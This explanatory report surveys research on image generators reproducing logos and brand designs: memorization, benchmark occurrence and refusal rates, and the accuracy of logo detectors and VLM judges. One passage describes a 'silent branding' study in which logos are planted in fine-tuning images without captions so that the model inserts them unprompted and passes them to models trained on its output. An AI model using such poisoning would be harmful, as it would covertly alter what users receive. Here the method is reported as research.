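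To fix this, they looked at which parts of the picture the network links to the end of the prompt during the last step, because copied regions show up unusually brightly there. Giving those regions more weight raised the figure from 56% to 93%.

That test used prompts already known to cause memorization. When Yarkoni and colleagues tried a related detector on their plain product prompts, it detected 72% of the copies (recall), and 52% of its warnings were correct (precision).

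### Extraction counts and trademarks

About 14% of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted were logos or posters, roughly 15 pictures out of 175 million. These figures don't measure how often Stable Diffusion produces logos. The search counted only near-identical copies of whole images, so it excluded cases such as a company's badge on a new jacket. It also focused on the captions most likely to give copies.

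The study does show that a model can return an existing logo almost pixel for pixel. Trademark owners don't have to prove copying, so this matters most for copyright. For the same reason, Chen and colleagues are wrong about trademarks when they write that the unmemorized parts of an image pose no litigation risk and can be ignored.

A copied detail can still be evidence of intent, as with the faint lines on Aldi's can. But a detail that a generator adds reveals little about the intent of a designer who has never seen the original.

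### Learning a mark as a concept

A model can learn a mark even if no caption mentions it. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) further trained an existing model, SDXL, on pictures of a toy in many settings, with captions that left the toy out. When they asked the model for "a cozy campfire scene", the toy appeared anyway.

They repeated the test with eight invented logos and two sets of training pictures, one of varied Midjourney images and one of tarot cards. Neither the captions nor the prompts mentioned the logos. The table gives the share of new images in which their software found the logo.

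| Training images containing the logo | Midjourney set | Tarot set |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.50% | 14.25% |
| 50% | 25.63% | 21.25% |
| 100% | 45.00% | 39.68% |

Two other models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, also learned to reproduce the logos, at rates between about 24% and 45%. Logos were much easier to learn when they were linked to a product. When the logo appeared only on backpacks, in 5% of the training images, it turned up in 48.5% of the images the researchers generated for that test. Real logos also tend to appear on particular products, which helps explain why a prompt for a running shoe can produce one.

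No single brand appears in as many as a quarter of the images on the web, so these rates don't apply to a general-purpose generator. They are more relevant to a small business that trains a model further on a few dozen pictures in a style it likes. If one company's logo is in many of those pictures, it may well appear in the images the model generates. Jang and colleagues also found that logos spread to a second model trained on the first one's output.

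In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many training images a large model needs before it can imitate something, meaning draw it recognisably in response to varied prompts rather than reproduce a particular picture. They took sets of 400 people or art styles, estimated how many images showed each one in training sets of billions, and generated 1,000 new images of each. The resemblance jumped at between 112 training images, for classical art styles, and 527, for celebrities.

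The study did not test logos, and the threshold for a logo could be higher or lower. Cluttered pictures seem to slow learning. One celebrity appeared in 706 training images but alone in only 6, and the model drew her poorly. Logos often appear in crowded scenes too, but they vary much less than faces do. The method compares different people and styles within one finished model, since training a new model for every number of training images would cost too much. It therefore assumes that all the people or styles in a set are about equally easy to learn.

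Leaving a company's own images out of the training data doesn't prevent this kind of learning. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows recognisable pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader from CommonCanvas-XL-C, a model trained only on photographs with Creative Commons licences. The prompts named the characters, and the guidance scale was between 10 and 20, above the 7.5 that Hoag and colleagues used. Openly licensed photographs can show costumes, toys and shop signs, and the photographer's licence doesn't give anyone rights in the sign.

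A brand name in the prompt makes a learned mark much more likely to appear. In *DOGS* (2026), a study of logo generation, ordinary methods reproduced specific trademarks most often when the prompt named the brand and hardly ever when it only described the design. A mark can also be strongly tied to an everyday word. In a sample gallery of prompts for the Apple logo, Hoag and colleagues found a recognisable Apple logo in 34 of 56 cases.

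Kim and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, distinguish a learned concept from a copied template by which pixels can change. Two kinds of small picture might each vary in 64 independent ways. In one, the variation affects the whole picture, so an object can turn or the light can shift. In the other, it is confined to one small patch and the remaining pixels stay fixed. Kim and Lee call the first "concept memorization" and the second "verbatim memorization". A logo that curves with the can it sits on is an example of concept memorization, so a detector that looks for fixed pixels may miss it.

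Some things barely vary in reality, so a model can reproduce them closely without overfitting. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (2024) compares how freely images can vary in a model with how freely they vary in the real data. A model that allows less variation than the data has overfitted, but if both allow very little, the model is accurate. Kim and Lee don't treat the second case as unwanted memorization, which makes sense for their example of a plain black background but less sense for a logo. Companies try to keep their logos the same everywhere, so a model that had learned cola cans perfectly would still draw the logo on them.

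### Resemblance by chance

Simple images can match without copying. When Nasr and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, and counted every output within 0.05 of a training image, nearly all the matches were blue skies or green landscapes. They got better results by checking whether the closest training image was unusually close compared with the next 50. A blue sky is close to hundreds of other blue skies, so this test does not flag it as a copy. A logo made of a plain circle or a single letter can also match without copying.

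Majhi and Bagchi show that a poor comparison can easily make a chance resemblance look like copying. One method checks whether a generated image is closer to a given training image than to a random selection of others. It often is, simply because the two show the same subject. On 2,365 control images that the model had not memorized, this method wrongly reported copying 596 times, about one in four.

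They recommend comparing each suspect image with control images that have gone through the same process. The model generates pictures from each control's caption, and the software scores how closely those pictures match the control. The result is the probability of seeing such a high score by chance:

*p* = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (1 + number of controls)

When none of 99 controls scores as high, *p* is 0.01. The test confirmed 36 of 61 images from a benchmark of memorized pictures, with the expected share of false findings limited to 5%. A version designed to catch occasional copying confirmed 46, so the model may still sometimes copy an image that fails the first test.

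*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) deals with a related problem, using artificial data built from nested parts. If the training set already contains most of the possible combinations of parts, many new outputs will match something in it anyway. The share that is really copied can be estimated as

copied share = (observed match rate − chance match rate) / (1 − chance match rate)

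Suppose 70% of a generator's simple emblems match something in its training data, and 60% would match by chance. The copied share is then (0.70 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 25%. For logos, the hard part is estimating the chance rate. One way would be to compare the outputs with marks designed after the training data was collected, because the model can't have copied those.

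## How often generators produce logos and brand designs

In tests by Hoag and colleagues, fourteen image generators returned recognisable protected content for about half of the prompts that named a company, character or celebrity, and for 27 to 28% of the prompts that only described one. All of these prompts referred to something well known, which most design briefs don't, so the rates don't measure how often an ordinary brief returns somebody else's logo. Nobody appears to have published that figure.

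### How Sony AI ran its benchmark

The Sony AI team listed 201 celebrities, fictional characters and company logos, and wrote nine prompts for each, for a total of 1,809. Logos account for 351 of the prompts, or 39 companies, from Adidas and Google to Tata Motors. The list mixes Western and Eastern names, and more and less famous ones. The team got the names from Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, so even the "less mainstream" companies are ones a small model could list.

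Three of the nine prompts name the subject. One is a bare template, and the other two add a description of up to 60 words. The remaining six omit the name. Two are descriptions of about 30 words, two are descriptions of about 60 words, and two are lists of up to 50 keywords. Llama wrote the descriptions, and a filter rejected any that contained the name or a known alias.

The unnamed prompts are meant to represent people who have no brand in mind, but some of them hint heavily at one. The short prompt for Apple asks for a commercial logo for a multinational technology firm headquartered in California, showing a stylised fruit with a bite taken out of it. Few people would type that unless they wanted the Apple logo.

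In March 2026 the researchers ran the prompts through three downloadable models and eleven commercial systems from Stability AI, Google, OpenAI, Runway and Amazon. They generated two images per prompt unless the system refused, and a VLM judged each image. They then calculated two rates, in which IP stands for intellectual property:

IP occurrence rate = (1/*N*) × Σ *D*(image)

generation refusal rate = (1/*N*) × Σ *B*(prompt)

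*N* is the number of prompts. *D* is 1 if the VLM finds recognisable protected content in the image and 0 if it doesn't. *B* is 1 if the system refuses the prompt and 0 if it returns an image. Both rates are fractions of all prompts, including refused ones. The first formula, as printed, allows for only one image per prompt, although the researchers made two. This matters because counting a prompt whenever either image shows a brand gives a higher rate than averaging the results for the two images.

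### What the fourteen systems returned

The table gives each system's rates for all 1,809 prompts, followed by its occurrence rate for logos that the prompt described without naming.

| System | Refusals, all prompts | Occurrence, all prompts | Logos, 60-word description | Logos, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 | 16% | 40% | 55% | 53% |
| Nano Banana | 11% | 45% | 49% | 54% |
| Imagen 4 | 5% | 49% | 36% | 40% |
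| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0% | 44% | 34% | 40% |
| Imagen 3 | 6% | 44% | 33% | 29% |
| PixArt-Sigma | 0% | 35% | 31% | 32% |
| Titan Image G2 | 50% | 17% | 31% | 29% |
| Stable Image Core | 1% | 42% | 30% | 40% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0% | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1% | 41% | 28% | 30% |
| Stable Image Ultra | 1% | 38% | 26% | 28% |
| Gen-4 Image | 31% | 19% | 23% | 28% |
| Nova Canvas | 37% | 14% | 18% | 19% |
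| DALL·E 3 | 11% | 18% | 14% | 15% |
| Average | 12% | 34% | 31% | 34% |

Each figure in the last two columns comes from only 78 prompts, two for each of the 39 logos. Chance could move a figure by about ten percentage points either way, so a gap like the one between 28% and 34% could easily be due to chance. The gap between OpenAI's two systems is far too wide for that. DALL·E 3 returned a logo for about one description in seven, and the newer GPT Image 1 returned one for more than half.

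The systems refused logo prompts less often than prompts in any other category. Gen-4 Image, Nova Canvas and Titan Image G2, the strictest of the fourteen, refused about 80% of the prompts that named their subject. They refused only 1 to 2% of logo prompts, compared with roughly 30 to 70% in the other four categories. Almost all the named prompts they accepted were for logos.

DALL·E 3 was the exception, refusing 24% of logo prompts, more than in any other category. Most of the refused prompts probably named the company, because it refused only 6% of the 60-word descriptions and 1% of the keyword lists. Refusals therefore can't explain why it returned so few logos from descriptions. OpenAI's safety notes mention rewriting users' prompts to protect intellectual property, which removes a brand without a refusal. *CIDER* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) left DALL·E out of its brand test because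 the model's filters and processing often removed branding before the image came back.

A low occurrence rate can also mislead someone who looks only at the images they receive. Titan Image G2 has a rate of 17%, but it refused half of the prompts, so about 34% of the images it returned contained something recognisable. That is almost the same as for PixArt-Sigma, which refused nothing. The mix differs, though, because Titan screened out many of the characters and celebrities but let the logos through.

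Logos had the highest average occurrence rate of the five categories, apparently because systems seldom refused prompts that named one. When the prompt gave only a description, superheroes and villains appeared more often than logos, at about 48%.

Prompts about the more famous names produced recognisable content 1.7 times as often as prompts about the less famous ones, while the rates for Eastern and Western names were about equal. Hoag and colleagues warn that the true gap between more and less famous names may be smaller, because a VLM can only identify brands covered by its training data.

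The refusal rates may also include refusals that had nothing to do with trademarks, because commercial systems typically report that a content filter stopped a request without saying why. Nano Banana didn't report whether its filter had stopped a request, so the researchers counted its "unknown" errors as refusals.

### Twelve brands and five models

Malarz and colleagues' UNBRANDING benchmark focuses on products and has 1,759 prompts for twelve brands: Adidas, Nike, Puma, BMW, Mercedes, Audi, Coca-Cola, Monster, Emirates, Singapore Airlines, McDonald's and Apple. They used GPT-5 to fill in a template that specifies the product, three of its features, the setting, the lighting and the style. For each brand, about 50 prompts include its name and up to 100 more use hints instead, such as "German car" for BMW.

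The brand presence score is the share of images in which the VLM judge, which considers shape as well as logos, picks the brand the prompt targeted. The table gives the average score for each type of product.

| Product | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SDXL | FLUX.1-schnell | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sportswear (three brands) | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Cars (three) | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
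| Airlines (two) | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Drinks (two) | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| McDonald's | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Apple | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| All twelve brands | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Malarz and colleagues conclude that newer models reproduce brands more faithfully, which is true on average, but most of the improvement comes from sportswear, McDonald's and Apple. Emirates already scored 0.93 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the oldest of the five models, and Audi's score barely changed, from 0.50 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 0.48 on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

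The scoring rule probably understates branding on cars. All three car brands in the set are German, so a model that generates an obvious Audi from a "German car" prompt meant to test for BMW scores zero, even though the image would still merit legal review.

The researchers don't give separate scores for prompts with and without the brand name, but the overall average implies a minimum for those without it. About 34% of the prompts name the brand. Even if FLUX.1-dev had produced the right brand for all of those, it would have had to score (0.73 − 0.34) / 0.66, or about 0.59, on the rest to reach its average of 0.73. The Sony AI team ran the same model and found logos for only 29 to 34% of descriptions that didn't name the brand.

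### Why the benchmarks disagree

Part of that gap comes from technical settings. Hoag and colleagues ran FLUX.1-dev at 512 by 512 pixels, with the same settings as the other two downloadable models, whereas Malarz and colleagues used the model's default settings. The choice of brands also matters, since all twelve in UNBRANDING are household names.

The selection of prompts probably matters more. Malarz and colleagues generated an image from every candidate prompt, had a captioning model describe it, and dropped the prompt if the caption didn't mention the brand. People then checked the remaining prompts. This makes sense for testing methods of removing brands, which requires images that contain them. But a score on prompts that have already produced the brand once will naturally be high.

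Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report even higher figures in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a benchmark that covers logos alongside violence, pornography and other unwanted content. For logos and characters, they collected pictures from the web and had GPT-4o write prompts to match. They ran the prompts through Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX and discarded those whose images lacked the intended content. On the remaining logo prompts, Stable Diffusion 3 scored 98% and FLUX 97%.

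Screening can't be the whole explanation, because CogView4 and HiDream also scored 97% and weren't used to choose the prompts. A prompt that makes one strong model produce a logo seems to make another do so too. Weaker models scored lower, with 74% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 53% for PixArt-alpha. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger models follow instructions better and that logos often depend on rendering text correctly.

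Their counting rule raises the rates further. They generated two images per prompt and counted the prompt if either image showed the logo. If each image has a chance *p* of showing it, independently of the other, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)²

With *p* at 49%, this comes to 74%, the figure for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Two images from the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so the true share of images with a logo is probably between 49% and 74%.

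Shen and colleagues avoided brand names altogether. They wrote 220 prompts that name no company but should bring one to mind, such as basketball shoes on a gym floor beside a sports drink. They ran them on Imagen 4, Seedream 3.0, SDXL and FLUX.1. A VLM listed every brand it suspected in each image, with a confidence *s* between 0 and 1, and the researchers combined these into a brand neutrality score:

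score = exp(−0.75 × (*s*₁ + 0.9*s*₂ + 0.81*s*₃ + …))

The confidences are ordered from highest to lowest, so the most obvious brand counts most. An image with no suspected brand scores 100%, one with a single certain brand scores 47%, and one with two scores 24%. The four models averaged between 30% and 32%.

Since a brand-free image scores 100%, an average of 32% means that at most 32% of the images were free of suspected brands, and at least 68% contained one. However, the researchers define "suspected" broadly enough to include a fairy-tale castle that looks like Disney's, and more than half of their prompts combine several products in one scene to get several brands to appear.

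All these rates also depend on automated judges, which often flag brands that aren't there. Because of these false positives and the choice of prompts, the published figures probably overstate what most commercial users would see.

### From benchmark prompts to ordinary design work

Google has published some evidence on what people ask image generators to make. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, 2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 in which people used Nano Banana through the Gemini chatbot. Their software grouped and summarised the text of the conversations without showing anyone individual prompts or images.

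The brand and marketing requests included restaurant menus, business cards, stickers and logos for food companies. Relatively few were for existing brands that Gemini recognised. Most were for original or fictional brands, or brands unknown to Gemini, although a significant share of the conversations could not be classified.

The typical request may be for a new business's logo, such as a bakery's, but neither Sony AI's benchmark nor UNBRANDING includes prompts of that kind. All the prompts in both benchmarks target a real, famous company, whether or not they name it.

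The Google study covers only what people typed, so someone who uploads a picture of a rival's can and writes "make mine look like this" would not show up as asking for a known brand. The researchers also did not look at what Nano Banana returned.

The overall rate depends on the mix of prompts. Sony AI's averages are 50% for prompts that name the subject and 27.5% for prompts that describe it. One third of its prompts name the subject, so the overall rate should be about (1/3 × 50%) + (2/3 × 27.5%), or 35%, which is close to the published average of 34%.

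Suppose a packaging studio runs 1,000 prompts in a month. Twenty name an existing brand, perhaps as a style reference, and should yield about 10 branded images. Another 30 happen to describe a famous product closely and should yield about 8. The other 950 do neither. None of these studies measured how often such plain prompts return a brand, so the table uses three guesses for that rate.

| Assumed rate for the 950 plain briefs | Branded images from plain briefs | Branded images in total | Overall rate |
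|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 28 | 2.8% |
| 5% | 48 | 66 | 6.6% |
| 20% | 190 | 208 | 20.8% |

The 50 prompts that resemble the benchmarks contribute the same 18 images each time, and the rest of the total depends on the guess. The right guess probably varies a lot by product. A studio advertising running shoes should expect a high rate, because the newer models readily put Nike and Puma on sportswear, while one designing letterheads for accountants can probably expect a low rate, at least for widely recognised brands.

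A studio could measure its own rate by having people check a random sample of its past images. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 200 would contain about 10 branded images, enough to tell 5% from 20% but not from 3%.

### Logo makers, packaging tools and newer models

There appears to be no published occurrence rate for any commercial logo maker, packaging tool or product-design tool. *DOGS* comes closest for logos. Its test covers 100 brands, each with three kinds of prompt: one that names the brand, one that describes the company and one that gives only visual cues. For each generated logo, the researchers measured how similar its CLIP embedding was to that of the brand's real logo. They then subtracted its similarity to the logo of another brand chosen at random, since all logos look somewhat alike:

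lift = similarity to the real logo − similarity to a random brand's logo

When the user's prompt was passed on unchanged, FLUX.1-schnell had an average lift of 0.20 for prompts that named the brand, 0.08 for prompts that described the company and 0.06 for prompts that gave visual cues. The figures for SDXL-Lightning were 0.13, 0.04 and 0.05.

The middle prompt is the most relevant to designers, because a new coffee chain's brief could read much like a description of an existing chain. But an average lift of 0.08 could mean either that every logo was slightly closer to the real one, or that 16 of the 100 were close copies with a lift of 0.5 and the other 84 had none. A trademark lawyer would worry about the 16 close copies but would probably ignore a slight similarity in every logo.

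*DesignTaste* (2026) compares AI-generated designs with award-winning work on tasks that include packaging and branding. It assesses whether a design meets the brief and works as a solution, so a near-copy of a successful package could do well on both criteria.

Designers also work from reference pictures, as Aldi's agency did. In *AI system behavior on images involving personal data and IP rights*, Muzychuk, Vysotska and colleagues uploaded nine registered EU trademarks to OpenAI, Artlist, OpenArt and Pixlr. They asked each service to redraw each mark with slight changes and, separately, to create a different image inspired by it. The services refused only one request.

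They compared the 71 resulting images with the originals using CLIP. On OpenAI's service, the average similarity was 0.73 for redrawn versions and 0.81 for images that were supposed to be different. Pixlr's images were also more similar to the original when it was asked for something different (0.46 against 0.43), while those from Artlist and OpenArt were slightly less similar. Asking for "inspiration" therefore does not guarantee an image that is less similar to the original.

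The test is small, and because all nine marks show people, even two unrelated drawings of a smiling child could get a fairly high CLIP score.

There also appear to be no comparable rates for general-purpose image models released since the Sony AI results of March 2026. The fourteen systems do not include Nano Banana Pro or Nano Banana 2, the successors to Google's Nano Banana. Among downloadable models, the more capable ones have generally drawn logos more often, so later models could well have higher rates when no safeguards block logos. In commercial systems, the provider's safeguards matter as much as the model, and the provider can change them at any time without releasing a new model.

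## Recognising known brands in an image

The occurrence rates for the fourteen generators are only as reliable as the VLM that judged the images. A packaging studio that screens its own images also depends on the accuracy of its tool. It can use a detector trained on images in which particular logos are marked with boxes, or ask a VLM whether an image shows any brand and which one. Both recognise only brands that appeared in their training data.

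### Training a detector on boxed logos

Malarz and colleagues built detectors of the first kind for their twelve brands. They collected 400 generated images per brand, and people drew a box around every logo, piece of brand lettering and distinctive design feature. That produced 4,370 logo boxes, 1,303 lettering boxes and 3,370 trade dress boxes. The researchers then trained a separate small detector for each brand with YOLO, a widely used family of fast object detectors. A detector of this kind works as follows:

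1. The network looks at the whole image and proposes many boxes, each with a label and a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. During training, the program compares these boxes with the ones people drew and adjusts the network to reduce the differences.
3. On a new image, the program discards boxes with low confidence. Where several boxes cover the same spot, it keeps the most confident one.
4. The boxes that remain show which brand features the detector has found, and where.

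To decide whether a proposed box is right, researchers measure how far it overlaps the box a person drew:

overlap score = area the two boxes share / total area the two boxes cover

If both boxes are 100 pixels square and one sits 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the overlap score is 0.67. Researchers commonly accept a box that scores 0.5 or more. At that threshold, the twelve detectors had a mean average precision of 0.85 out of 1, a measure that combines precision and recall across all confidence levels. The test images were of the same kind as the training images, which are easier for a detector than unfamiliar kinds.

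The boxes show a designer exactly what triggered the warning. But to add a thirteenth brand, someone would have to collect another few hundred images, draw the boxes and train the model again.

### Asking a VLM

A vision-language model (VLM) does not need bounding boxes. Its image encoder converts the image into lists of numbers, and its projector translates those lists into the form that a language model uses for words. The language model then generates an answer to a written question about the image, one piece of text at a time.

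Hoag and colleagues had their VLM give only one name per image. If there were several protected subjects, it had to prefer the largest, then the most central, then the most famous. One name is enough to count the images that contain a protected subject, but a designer who removed the named brand would have to check the image again for others.

VLMs are much better at naming brands than at locating them. *Logo-VGR* (Liang, Fei and colleagues, 2025), a study by Nankai University and ByteDance, tested a small VLM on finding logos in product photographs. Its average precision rose from 0.06 to 0.63 after training on about 300,000 examples, and to 0.78 after further training that rewarded accurate boxes around the logos.

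### How well VLMs judge

The first systematic test of VLMs for this task used fictional characters rather than logos. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 images for Iron Man, Batman, Spider-Man, Superman and Super Mario. Some showed the character, and the others were deliberate look-alikes, made by steering a generator away from the character while describing someone similar. Ten people voted on the 50 hardest images.

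Seven VLMs then classified the images, with and without a few labelled examples. Recall was mostly above 0.8, but precision was mostly below 0.6, so the VLMs flagged most of the characters along with many look-alikes. Super Mario was the exception, with precision as high as 0.82.

As a baseline, a program that flagged every image would have perfect recall, and its precision would equal the share of images that show the character. The table compares that share, as it appears from the paper's dataset figures, with the precision of Claude 3.5, which had 100% recall throughout.

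| Character | Share of images showing the character | Claude 3.5, no examples | Claude 3.5, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-Man | 41% | 42% | 56% |
| Batman | 51% | 51% | 57% |
| Iron Man | 44% | 43% | 44% |
| Superman | 53% | 55% | 56% |
| Super Mario | 64% | 64% | 75% |

Without examples, Claude 3.5 did no better than a program that always outputs yes. Examples helped with some characters but hardly at all with Iron Man or Superman.

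The researchers asked another VLM, GPT-4o mini, about look-alikes it had wrongly flagged, and its answers mentioned single features such as a moustache, a cape or golden armour. But they had asked for "a plausible reason" why the image was a violation, so the VLM would probably have given one whatever the cause of the mistake. The test was also unusually hard, since most images in ordinary design work are not made to resemble something famous.

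Hoag and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer VLMs and 14,809 images, of which 5,928 came from the web and 8,881 from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They compared 14 freely downloadable VLMs, from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters, and ranked them mainly by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The scores ranged from 57.8% to 71.3%. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B had the highest score and the best accuracy, at 67.7%, and became the judge for the generation tests. When it correctly flagged an image with a single protected subject, it named the subject correctly 89.6% of the time. Within each family, larger models were generally better, but the gains shrank with size. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B matched or beat a model almost eight times as large.

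About 46% of the images were positive, so a program that flagged every image would have an F1 of 63.5%. An F1 of 71.3% is only 7.8 points higher, and the weakest of the 14 VLMs scored below 63.5%.

The winning VLM's published accuracy of 67.7% on 14,809 images means it made about 4,780 mistakes. Combined with its published F1 of 71.3%, this implies that it correctly flagged about 5,940 of the 6,885 positive images and wrongly flagged about 3,840 of the 7,924 negative ones. Its estimated recall is therefore 86%, its precision 61% and its false-positive rate 48%.

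The 48% is almost certainly too high because of how the researchers labelled the images. They collected each image for a particular brand, character or celebrity and recorded whether that one appeared in it. The VLM, however, had to look for any brand, character or celebrity. If an image collected for Adidas showed a Nike shoe instead, it would be labelled negative, and the VLM's correct "yes" would count as a mistake.

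The generation tests provide a cross-check on the VLM's false alarms. FLUX.1-dev, which refused nothing, generated images from 92 short descriptions of celebrities, and the VLM flagged only about 1% of the images. Most showed nobody in particular, so the VLM can have raised very few false alarms on them. Portraits are very different from packaging, though, and Hoag and colleagues don't report a separate detection score for logos.

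The recall figure also covers only 123 of the 201 names, because there were no positive images for the other 78. The test doesn't measure what the best commercial VLMs can do, since Hoag and colleagues used only downloadable models so that others could repeat their work.

### A VLM against boxed detectors

Malarz and colleagues compared the two kinds of recogniser on 1,200 branded images and 1,200 generic ones. The table gives the published results for their chosen VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, and for the YOLO detectors. The last row is calculated from the first two.

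| Measure | VLM | YOLO detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.8% | 54.3% |
| Brand-free images wrongly flagged | 21.3% | 14.0% |
| Correlation with human labels | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy on all 2,400 images, if the first row covers only branded ones | 84.8% | 70.2% |

The first two rows can't both describe the whole test set. Wrongly flagging 21.3% of 1,200 brand-free images makes about 255 errors, but an accuracy of 90.8% on 2,400 images allows only about 221. The appendix defines accuracy as assigning the correct brand label "among the benchmark classes", without stating which images that covers. If accuracy covers only the branded half, the VLM still scores higher, but by about 15 points instead of 36.

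The paper's text also states that the VLM produces fewer false positives than YOLO, but its table shows the reverse. Based on the table, a studio that mainly wants to avoid false alarms would choose the bounding-box detectors and accept that they miss more.

YOLO may have performed poorly largely because of its training. Each detector was the smallest version available and was trained on 320 images. The researchers suspect that the detectors relied too much on overall colour and shape. A larger detector trained on more varied examples could do better, so the comparison is weak evidence against bounding-box detectors in general.

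VLMs also differ widely in how often they wrongly flag brand-free images. With the best of four prompts, this false-positive rate ranged from 19% for a smaller Qwen model to 56% for the smallest Gemma model. The wording of the prompt also mattered. One LLaVA model had a false-positive rate of 33% with the best prompt but averaged 54% across all four. A studio that changes its VLM or prompt should therefore measure its error rates again.

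### When branded images are rare

Half the images in that test were branded, and precision falls as branded images become rarer. Suppose a business generates 10,000 images, 200 of them branded, and uses a detector with 90% recall and a 20% false-positive rate. The detector finds 180 of the branded images but also wrongly flags 1,960 of the other 9,800, so only about 8% of its 2,140 flags are correct.

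The general formula, where *b* is the share of images that are branded, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, is

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The table keeps the 200 branded images and the 90% recall but changes the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Wrong flags | Total flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 4,704 | 4,884 | 4% |
| 20% | 1,960 | 2,140 | 8% |
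| 14% | 1,372 | 1,552 | 12% |
| 2% | 196 | 376 | 48% |
| 0.5% | 49 | 229 | 79% |

Improving recall would barely help. Even if the detector found all 200 branded images, only 9% of its flags would be correct at a false-positive rate of 20%. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall below 2%.

A detector with 8% precision can still save work. It clears 7,860 of the 10,000 images, and only 20 of those, or about one in 400, are branded. At a minute per image, checking the flagged ones takes about 36 hours, compared with 167 for all 10,000. That is worthwhile for a product launch, but less so for early sketches that the designer will mostly throw away.

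A second detector could check the flagged images. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 162 of the 180 branded images and only 392 of the 1,960 false alarms, raising precision to 29%. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because the two detectors are likely to make mistakes on the same images, such as a plain shoe with a curved stripe.

### Small, regional and new brands

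Liang and colleagues cite a World Intellectual Property Organization count of about 88.2 million active trademark registrations worldwide in 2023, and a figure of more than 5 million brands on TikTok. One brand can have many registrations, but drawing boxes for millions of logos is still impractical. A VLM covers more brands because it learned from a huge collection of images and text. However, it knows less about less famous brands and doesn't indicate when a logo is outside its knowledge, so "no brand" may mean that the image is clean or that the logo wasn't in the VLM's training data. Published tests provide little evidence about this limit because they mostly cover well-known brands.

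Training a VLM on a list of known brands can make it worse at recognising brands outside that list. Liang and colleagues showed a VLM product images with three candidate logos and asked it to pick the matching one or "none of the above". They trained it on 373 common brands and tested it on those and 109 others. The table gives the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter VLM.

| Version | Brands in the training set | Other brands |
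|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67% | 82% |
| After ordinary training on the right answers | 82% | 79% |
| After Logo-VGR training | 83% | 92% |

Ordinary training improved the VLM's performance on the brands it was trained on but slightly reduced it on others. The Logo-VGR method also rewarded the model for pointing to the logo and for explaining the comparison soundly, which seems to have taught it to compare logos instead of memorising them. Before training, common brands were harder for the model, apparently because their logos have more variants and attract more counterfeits.

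The 92% depends on having the right logo among the candidates. Liang and colleagues used a separate search of a logo database to find the three candidates, whereas a detector working from memory has none to choose from.

New marks cause the same difficulty, because neither kind of recogniser can identify a logo that first appeared after its training data was collected. After a rebrand, it may recognise only the old version. Hoag and colleagues' test is unlikely to show this, because they used only web images from before 2022 to exclude AI-generated ones. Thatchers registered its lemon cider label about three months after launching the drink, so a mark can be enforceable long before any detector has been trained on it.

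### Partial and altered logos

Generated logos are often cropped, half hidden behind a hand or slightly wrong. *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement in the Visual Projector* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four vision language models (VLMs) could still read logos altered in nine ways. Blurring, flipping, rotating and inverting the colours made almost no difference, and the three stronger VLMs stayed about 97 to 99% accurate on logos with text. Covering parts of the logo with black rectangles cut their accuracy to between 57 and 59%.

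The drop is partly due to the test, which required the exact text. If a rectangle hides three letters, no reader can be sure what they are, though a person might still guess the brand. But generators do produce images like a half-covered logo on a crumpled crisp packet, and these may get past a check that works well on clean logos.

VLMs also report brand names that aren't written in the image. When shown logos consisting only of a symbol, the four VLMs reported text in more than half of cases, and instructing them to report only visible text did not prevent this. This is partly useful for brand detection, since a VLM that answers "McDonald's" when shown golden arches without text has recognised the mark. It also suggests how false alarms arise, because VLMs easily associate simple shapes with famous brands. Circular logos led to the most reports of absent text, perhaps because many well-known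 marks, including those of several car makers, are circles.

Vision language models (VLMs) can miss small changes to a well-known logo. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) edited such logos, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas three, and put them on realistic shoes and cars. The five VLMs they tested all counted the stripes, points or curves correctly on the original logos. On the altered ones, they were right only 17.57% of the time for shoes and 0.44% for cars, and they usually gave the number in the real logo.

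This test measured counting, not how often a VLM flags an altered logo. It suggests that a VLM will often treat a four-striped shoe as an Adidas shoe, which is what a designer looking for near-copies would want. But a VLM is a poor source on how the design differs from the original, because its written comparison may describe the real logo instead of the one in the image. A lawyer assessing similarity should have someone compare the two side by side.

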